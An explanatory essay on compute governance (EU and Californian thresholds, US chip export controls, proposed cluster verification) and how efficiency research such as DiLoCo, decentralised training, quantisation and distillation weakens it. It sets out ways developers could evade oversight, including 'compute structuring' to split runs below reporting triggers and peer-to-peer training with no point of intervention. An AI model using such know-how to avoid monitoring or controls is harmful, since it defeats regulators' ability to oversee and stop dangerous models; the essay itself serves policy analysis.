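# Should safety-minded researchers publish efficiency work that weakens the means of governing AI?

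## What are the governance levers, and what research weakens them?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power, or "compute". Developers train a modern AI model, a large neural network, by adjusting billions of its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes text, images or other data. Training the most capable models, known as frontier models, takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find, count and restrict far more easily than ideas or software. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

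All of these measures depend on frontier training needing a lot of hardware, and much ordinary computer science aims to reduce that need. Researchers look for ways to train one model across distant sites, shrink finished models until they run on modest machines, and reach the same ability with fewer calculations. This efficiency work saves money and electricity and opens the field to people without large budgets. It also weakens the governance levers, meaning the things a government can measure or restrict to influence AI development. Researchers who do this work and worry about the dangers of AI have to decide whether to publish it.

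### Why compute can be governed

The usual starting point is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It compares compute with the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and human talent) and identifies four properties that make compute practical to control.

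- **Detectability.** Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the capacity of the links between them.
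- **Supply chain concentration.** One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. Algorithms get "low" for detectability and excludability, because anyone can easily copy a published paper, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Publishing efficiency research is a problem mainly because it reduces the need for chips, which governments can control, by releasing algorithms that they can hardly control once they are public.

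The four properties would be of little use if compute had little effect on what a model can do. As evidence that compute does matter, Sastry and colleagues point to the finding that performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute. They list algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach.

### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate of the compute C that goes into training a language model is

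C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is a rule of thumb. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the EU's official guidelines of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 133 times as much compute, for instance by training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

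The same European Commission (2025) guidelines also describe a hardware-based estimate, calculated from the number of chips, how long they ran and their actual speed. The two estimates should roughly agree. Neither accounts for the quality of the training method, so a developer who finds a better method can get a more capable model from the same C. C is also the same whether the chips were in one building or ten.

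### Thresholds in law

Regulators cannot examine every model, so lawmakers set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model gets closer attention. The EU and California both have such thresholds in force.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).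 The Commission can move the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as subject to the same obligations if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has two tiers of duties. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their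 internal use of models.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting threshold in October 2023, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. State laws face some federal hostility, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's, according to Moses (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

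Developers may cross the EU or Californian threshold, but doing so brings legal duties. Compliance also depends on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them.

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months, according to Ansari, so more and more models cross the threshold. Efficiency gains have the opposite effect, letting models of a given ability stay below it. The Californian legislature anticipated this problem, at least in outline. It found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and a state department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

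### Chip export controls

Export controls act earlier, by limiting who can get the hardware. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has restricted exports to China of chips above set performance levels and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models. Under licence conditions in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a seller may still ship a given product to China and Macau, up to half the volume it ships to US customers, provided that the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users.

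Remote use had been the large gap in export controls, because a company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

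Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. The threshold applies to the total in a single data centre or across a group of "linked data centers" that share work over a network, so the BIS rule already covers computation spread over several sites.

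Export controls limit access to chips as a proxy for limiting AI capabilities. A developer who learns to do more with the same number of chips weakens the controls without breaking any rule. Enforcement also has problems unrelated to efficiency. Ansari points out that the controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through third countries, but don't give officials the means to do either.

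### Registration and monitoring of clusters

Proposed international systems would go further by tracking where AI chips are and what they do, but none is in force. The nearest precedent was a provision of the revoked Executive Order 14110 that required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how countries might check each other's compliance. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either by counting those in data centres or by tracking new ones from the factory. They would then install cameras or rely on devices that report a chip's location. Each data centre would keep accounts of its chip-hours, and inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work to check those accounts. The aim is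 to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Another option in the same report is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but its connection to the outside would be fast enough only to send out a model's answers, and too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. Efficiency research threatens this mechanism most directly, because the limit works only while training needs a lot of communication.

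Scher and Thiergart think verification feasible given enough political will, but they say that most of their methods need years of development, and they name algorithmic progress and distributed training among the core difficulties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and asked which part fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Their answer is the detection of undeclared facilities. Tracking new chips and supervising declared sites hold up better, because inspectors can follow each chip individually however small the cluster. (One draft treaty would also restrict some of the research itself.)

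### Three families of efficiency work

**Communication-efficient training** lets separated groups of chips train the same model while exchanging far less data. The best-known example is DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. A single developer can use such methods to train across several sites (distributed training), and independent participants can use them to pool their hardware (decentralised training).

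Research on **compression and cheaper inference** lowers the cost of running a finished model (inference). Engineers store the parameters at lower precision (quantisation), remove some of them (pruning), train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or get more output from the same chips.

**Algorithmic progress** is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, due to better methods rather than better chips. It has many sources, including new network designs, training recipes and choices of data, and the gains compound.

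| | Compute thresholds | Chip export controls | Registration and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Communication-efficient training** | The total stays the same, but is harder to add up across sites and owners (quantifiability) | Scattered or poorly connected chips become useful for large runs (excludability) | A large run no longer needs one large site (detectability) |
| **Compression and cheaper inference** | A distilled model can be more able than its own training compute suggests (quantifiability) | Capable models run on chips outside the controls (excludability, supply chain concentration) | Running a model takes too little hardware to stand out (detectability) |
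| **Algorithmic progress** | Models of a given ability fall below a fixed line (quantifiability) | A limited stock of chips goes further (excludability) | Smaller clusters start to matter, so there are more to find (detectability) |

Communication-efficient training changes the physical facts that make compute governable, such as the concentration of training in a single enormous building. Algorithmic progress leaves those facts alone, so inspectors can count FLOP as well as before, but 10^25 FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did when lawmakers chose that threshold. A regulator can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, though the rules would then cover more developers, but changing the threshold can't return training to a single building.

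Compression mostly affects control over the use of models, where compute governance was already weak. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance works less well for small deployments, especially once the parameters are freely available, because developers can often compress or distil a large model to run on a wider range of hardware.

### Doing, publishing and releasing

Arguments about "whether to publish" often run together three decisions that have different consequences.

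Researchers first decide whether to do the work at all. Sastry and colleagues observe that talent can be a means of governance because researchers can refuse to work on a project. They cite the Google employees whose protest led the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Unpublished work still strengthens whichever organisation holds it, and it can leak.

Readers of a paper learn that a method works and roughly how, but they still have to build it. For training software that runs on thousands of chips, that can take a skilled team months. Releasing working code removes much of this work, which most helps people who could not have done it themselves. A well-staffed laboratory may need only the paper, or only the knowledge that the method is possible.

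The decisions also differ in whether a researcher can reverse them. A researcher who withholds a result can publish it later, and one who publishes a paper without code can release the code later, but neither can make the paper or code secret again once it is public.

### The researchers in question

Safety-minded researchers are people who think advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale and who choose their work partly to reduce that danger. They work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profits. They disagree about which regulation to favour, and some favour none.

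Safety-minded researchers cannot dismiss the effect of faster training methods on export controls as easily as most engineers do, because much of the case for governing compute comes from their colleagues. Several of Sastry's co-authors worked at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. A paper that makes distributed training practical may weaken a verification scheme that a colleague is designing.

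Safety-minded researchers have unusually good reasons to want efficiency. A university group with a few dozen chips may be able to study a large model only after somebody has compressed it. A company that uses a second AI model to check the first one's outputs pays for the inference on every check, and will check more if each check costs less. Withholding efficiency work would therefore also hinder safety research.

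## How does communication-efficient training weaken the levers?

Frontier developers put thousands of chips in one building largely because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Communication-efficient training partly removes that reason. The effect on governance depends on how well the methods work at large scale and on who owns enough chips to use them.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

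The simplest way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips, or worker, holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. From that share it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which to adjust it. The workers then average their gradients and all apply the same adjustment:

θ ← θ − η × (1/k) Σ gᵢ

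Here θ stands for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient from worker i, k for the number of workers and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. Every copy gets the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. This requires each worker to send and receive about as many numbers as the model has parameters at every step before it can start the next.

Without methods that reduce communication, training a large model over the public internet is impractical. The research group Epoch AI worked out an extreme case in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). With home connections that upload at 60 Mbit/s, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years, because each of some 235,000 updates would take eight days to transmit.

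A company that can afford to build its own network can train across many sites whether or not anyone publishes communication-efficient methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt cluster spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most. The plan uses plain data parallelism and needs no new algorithm. Communication-efficient methods make the most difference to people who have to use existing networks.

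### DiLoCo, step by step

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the workers train alone for a long time between exchanges.

1. All k workers start from the same shared parameters, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.
2. Each worker makes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, with no contact with the others. These are the inner steps. Worker i ends up with its own version of the parameters, θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾.
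3. The workers work out how far each of them has moved and average the differences:

   Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1/k) Σ (θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)

4. They use Δ⁽ᵗ⁾, the "outer gradient", to update the shared parameters, and the next round begins from there.

The update in step 4 uses Nesterov momentum, which in its usual form is

v⁽ᵗ⁾ = 0.9 v⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + Δ⁽ᵗ⁾

θ⁽ᵗ⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − 0.7 (Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.9 v⁽ᵗ⁾)

The momentum v is a running total of past outer gradients in which older rounds count for less, so the shared model keeps moving in directions that the workers' updates have had in common for several rounds. Douillard and colleagues settled on the values 0.7 and 0.9. Values of 1 and 0 would make the new parameters the average of the workers' copies. That older method, federated averaging, did worse in their tests.

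The main experiment started with a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training on C4, a public collection of web text. Eight workers, each with a different kind of text, then trained it for another 64,000 steps. With H = 500, this took only 128 exchanges. The results are in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

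| Method | Exchanges | Time | Compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, data parallelism | Every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | Every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same compute and one five-hundredth of the communication. It did worse than a single worker that used the same compute but took eight times as long, and Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the work makes each FLOP less productive. The method was otherwise robust. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%, and randomly dropping half of the workers' contributions raised it by 2.1%. But using more than eight workers helped little, and the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about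 a thousandth of the size of the leading models of the time.

### What the saving means in bandwidth

Take a model with 10 billion parameters and suppose that the workers send each value as 2 bytes. One exchange is then 20 GB, or 160 gigabits. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the average data rates are:

- data parallelism, with an exchange every 10 seconds: 160 Gbit ÷ 10 s = 16 Gbit/s
- DiLoCo with H = 500, with an exchange every 5,000 seconds: 160 Gbit ÷ 5,000 s = 32 Mbit/s
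- the same with 4-bit values, so 5 GB per exchange: 40 Gbit ÷ 5,000 s = 8 Mbit/s

The last two would fit on a home connection, at least on paper.

However, these are averages, and the original DiLoCo sends everything in one burst while the chips wait. Over a 32 Mbit/s link, the burst would take 5,000 seconds, as long as the computing itself, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the wait to 5% of the computing time would require a 640 Mbit/s link. The example also leaves out the data each worker has to receive, and it assumes that all workers are equally fast and nothing breaks.

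Memory is a harder obstacle to overcome, because each worker still has to hold the whole model. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, count five stored values per parameter, compared with three for data parallelism. At 4 bytes each, the five values take up 200 GB for a model with 10 billion parameters. A laptop therefore can't serve as a worker, which is normally a group of data-centre chips connected by fast links.

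The bandwidth figures also don't account for the loss in model quality, which grows with the number of workers. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments with DiLoCo that going from one worker to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as many FLOP as a centralised one to get the same result.

### Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo

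Streaming DiLoCo reduces the bursts by having workers exchange a few layers of the model at a time, on a staggered schedule, while they keep computing. The workers also cut each value they send to 4 bits. Douillard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, and reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. It cut the data exchanged between the two workers 400-fold, from 4,418 terabytes to 11 over the whole run. Peak bandwidth was an eighth of what sending the whole model at once would have required.

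In a simulation in the same paper, data parallelism needed links of 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s to keep chips busy 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s for all three. Its requirement hardly rose with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send data.

Both methods still make every worker wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets each worker train at its own speed. Workers send pieces of their models to a central program, the syncer, which waits briefly for slower workers and then combines whatever has arrived, even if it came from only one worker. The syncer gives more weight to workers that have processed more text. If a worker fails, the others keep training, and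 it catches up when it returns.

The benefit appears at cluster sizes that nobody has built. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, eight decoupled workers spent 88% of their time on useful training. With data parallelism, the figure was 58% when training could continue without the broken chips and 27% when it had to stop for them. Real models with up to 5 billion parameters, trained under the simulated failures, did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. Without failures, the same was true for models with up to 9 billion parameters.

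Google DeepMind has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that it trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The links ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which data centres can often get from existing connections. For a simulated run across eight data centres, the announcement reports a bandwidth of 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism.

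The stated purposes of all this work are practical. The 2023 paper is motivated by the difficulty of powering thousands of chips in one place and wiring them together. The 2026 work is mainly about hardware failures, but it also aims to make use of idle capacity and older chips. In that work, two types of Google's own chips, running at different speeds, could share one training run without loss of quality. The power problem is real. Epoch AI reports that US grid operators take over 55 months to process a connection request of more than 200 megawatts. A researcher at a large company could work on any of these problems without thinking about regulation.

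### How large are decentralised runs?

All the DiLoCo experiments so far had one owner, but start-ups have used the same ideas for decentralised training over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest such run and compares it with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 from Prime Intellect and Consilience from Nous Research. The compute figures below use the formula C = 6ND. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

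| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

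INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo and exchanged data every 100 steps, and its chips spent about 82% of the time computing. Covenant-72B used a relative of DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes, which makes each message more than 146 times smaller. Its participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, over links of 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A scoring program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain handled coordination and rewards.

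The score is impressive beside those of earlier attempts, but Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues say that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison loose. The run was also decentralised only in the sense that it linked small professional installations, not millions of home computers. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but never more than 20 in any one round, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are top-end data-centre chips.

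In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If the gap keeps narrowing fourfold a year, it will close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, but doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

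No one knows how long the growth can last, but Epoch AI uses other pooled computing projects to estimate a ceiling. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI cluster capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both comparisons are loose, because simulating proteins is a different kind of work from training and Bitcoin miners earn money.

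For compute thresholds, though, distance to the frontier is the wrong measure, because the thresholds do not move with it. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's duties begin. If decentralised runs grow 20-fold a year, one would pass that threshold around spring 2027, with the frontier still far ahead. It is not obvious who would then have to notify the Commission.

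### What happens to the levers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised this problem early, in issue 367 of the weekly newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He was responding to DiPaCo, a Google method that builds on DiLoCo and trains different parts of a model in different places. Clark argued that much AI policy assumes that a model sits in one big data centre and that there are few enough of these to control. Effective distributed training would break such policy, and Google had a strong reason to develop it, because it wanted models too large for any existing site. The evidence at the time was slight, consisting of a prototype that used 256 separate groups of chips to match an ordinary model of 1.3 billion parameters.

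Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) examine the consequences in more detail in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They distinguish distributed from decentralised training because each poses a different problem for governments.

Both distributed and decentralised training runs are harder to detect. A distributed run uses several large sites instead of one enormous one, and inspectors can still find these, but a decentralised run may have no site worth inspecting. Communication-efficient training also weakens limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips, such as the one Scher and Thiergart proposed for verifying treaties. If Google's simulated figures hold, such a limit would have to be more than 200 times lower to constrain Decoupled DiLoCo than to constrain data parallelism.

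A developer could avoid scrutiny under thresholds by splitting one large run into parts that each look too small to attract attention, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. The legal duties don't change, since the law counts the total, but a cloud company that sees only one part has no reason to report it. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make this much more feasible. They are unsure whether anyone would try it, and suggest that cloud companies share information to detect it.

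Proliferation comes mainly from decentralised training, which gives more people a way to build capable models, above all if the companies that now release their models openly stop doing so. Kryś and colleagues expect it to go furthest in post-training, the later stage in which developers sharpen a finished model's skills. Much of that work consists of generating and scoring answers, which separate machines can do with little contact. (They also see benefits in wider access, such as less concentrated power.)

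The last effect is that governments lose a way to stop a dangerous model. Today they could go to the data centres that train it or run it on a large scale. Even a model that anyone can download needs such hardware to serve many users. A true peer-to-peer network, in which the participants coordinate among themselves and replace any that drop out, would offer no obvious place to intervene. No training network had reached that stage when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and Covenant-72B had not either. Its participants exchanged updates through the storage service of a single company, Cloudflare, and depended on a validator to choose which ones to use. A government with authority over either could probably have interrupted the run.

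### Who owns the chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think the fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, no matter how many buildings that capacity is spread across. Regulators who can no longer rely on watching one building can still track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of compute.

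This seems right for distributed training at the frontier, and it makes Clark's warning much weaker. It applies less to models behind the frontier, which need fewer chips and so have many more possible owners. One supporting argument in the Transformer article, that the huge amounts of fibre between sites would reveal a hidden project, is also weaker now that Google has trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions at speeds that need no new cables. The article itself warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, needs less communication and could make runs harder to track.

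Low-communication training weakens export controls less than it weakens monitoring. It changes how developers can use compute, as Kryś and colleagues put it, but its efficiency losses mean that they need somewhat more of it. A shortage of chips therefore still limits them. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future for these reasons, and suggest putting more emphasis in them on memory and on the links inside a server, which the new methods do not replace.

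Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't give a country under export controls more chips, but it can let the country use more of its existing chips in a single training run. The country may own many chips that are old, of mixed types or scattered over small sites, which the method is good at combining.

Rules that rely on detecting large clusters are more vulnerable. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Rahman (2026) concludes that regulators must design these rules to cover distributed training as well.

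## How do compression, cheaper inference and better algorithms weaken the levers?

Compression, faster inference and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas communication-efficient training changes where it can put them. Compression mostly helps people run models that others have trained. Better algorithms help people train their own, and they also lower the FLOP count on which the legal thresholds depend.

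### Quantisation

A chip has to hold a model's parameters in memory while it runs the model. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the memory needed is:

- at 16 bits: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- at 8 bits: 70 billion × 1 byte = 70 GB
- at 4 bits: 70 billion × ½ byte = 35 GB

An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version needs two, which leaves little room for the text the model is processing. The 4-bit version fits on one H100, or on two gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each.

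Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so engineers divide the parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.70 and the stored values are whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale is then 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. A parameter of 0.12 is stored as 1, which the chip reads back as 0.1, and −0.33 is stored as −3 and read back as −0.3. The rounding error is never more than half the scale. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 64 parameters adds about 2 GB to the 35 GB. The errors partly cancel when the chip adds up thousands of products, so a large model usually loses little ability at 4 bits, but the losses grow quickly with fewer bits.

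The smaller version is also faster. To produce one token, the chip normally reads every parameter from memory, and for a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. At 1,000 GB per second, the read takes 140 milliseconds per token with 16-bit parameters and 35 milliseconds with 4-bit parameters.

Once a model's parameters are public, anyone with one or two ordinary chips can run a quantised version, and a register of large clusters wouldn't include their hardware. But quantising a finished model doesn't change its training compute, so it has no effect on thresholds based on training compute.

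A developer who can train in 8 bits instead of 16 needs about half as many chips to perform the same number of FLOP in the same time, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The legal thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, but the US measure of chip performance adjusts for precision.

### Distillation

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token actually came next in a text. In distillation, a trained "teacher" model supplies a probability for every token that might have come next, and a smaller "student" learns to match them. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney. The student's training minimises

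L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Each token carries more information than in ordinary training, so the student needs less computation to reach a given ability. DistilBERT, an early example that writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI describe in a joint article, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

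As a hypothetical example of how distillation affects a compute threshold, suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then distils it into a student with 8 billion parameters using 2 trillion tokens.

- Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Running the teacher on the student's text, at about 2 operations per parameter per token: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
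- Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP

Training the student takes about a hundredth of the compute set as the EU threshold, while training the teacher takes well over the threshold. Policies typically count only the student's run, according to Epoch AI. They differ on the related practice of training on text that another model has written. The EU counts the compute used to generate that text, but the revoked US executive order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as the main stage of training.

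Distillation can work from a model's written answers alone, so a company may be able to distil a competitor's model through the competitor's public service. A developer that is short of chips then benefits from compute it never owned, which weakens export controls. But somebody has to train the original model (the teacher) first, and the model distilled from it (the student) seldom does better on all tasks. A regulator that oversees the teacher's developer can therefore still examine new abilities where they first appear, though it has much less control over their spread to other models.

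### Cheaper inference, and why it speeds up training

Quantisation is one way to make inference cheaper. Speculative decoding is another, and it leaves the model's answers unchanged. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters for each one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes hardly longer than producing one token.

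The check works as follows. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model had given too little probability. This correction makes the output statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone. If the program accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

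(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. The method saves time but not arithmetic, because the chips also compute guesses that the program throws away.

Better attention kernels are another example. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones, and a kernel is a low-level program that carries out a step like this on a chip. For a text of 16,000 tokens, a full table of comparisons has 256 million entries, or about half a gigabyte at 2 bytes each, and a model makes many such tables. FlashAttention, a kernel from 2022, computes the table in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding, and the chip spends much less time moving data.

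These methods used to matter mainly because they cut the cost of running finished models. They now also speed up training, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from attempts that it generates through inference. If inference takes 80% of training time and becomes three times faster, each training round takes 0.2 + 0.8/3 ≈ 0.47 of its former time, so training runs about twice as fast.

The gains from this stage of training can be large. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77% after extra training that likely took less than a tenth of the original compute, and with longer reasoning for each answer. In 2025 developers were increasing the compute they used for such training about tenfold every three to five months.

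A faster kernel or a better way of guessing tokens doesn't reduce the FLOP counted under a law. It mainly weakens export controls, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips can use them for more attempts, and so more training.

### How long does a fixed threshold last?

Better training methods do reduce the FLOP count. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls g-fold every year. A model that takes C₀ today will take

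C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. To find out when the requirement has fallen tenfold, set gᵗ = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

The Californian threshold is ten times the European one, so the formula also gives the time until an ability that now takes a training run at the Californian threshold takes only a run at the European threshold. That time depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g differ by a factor of twenty.

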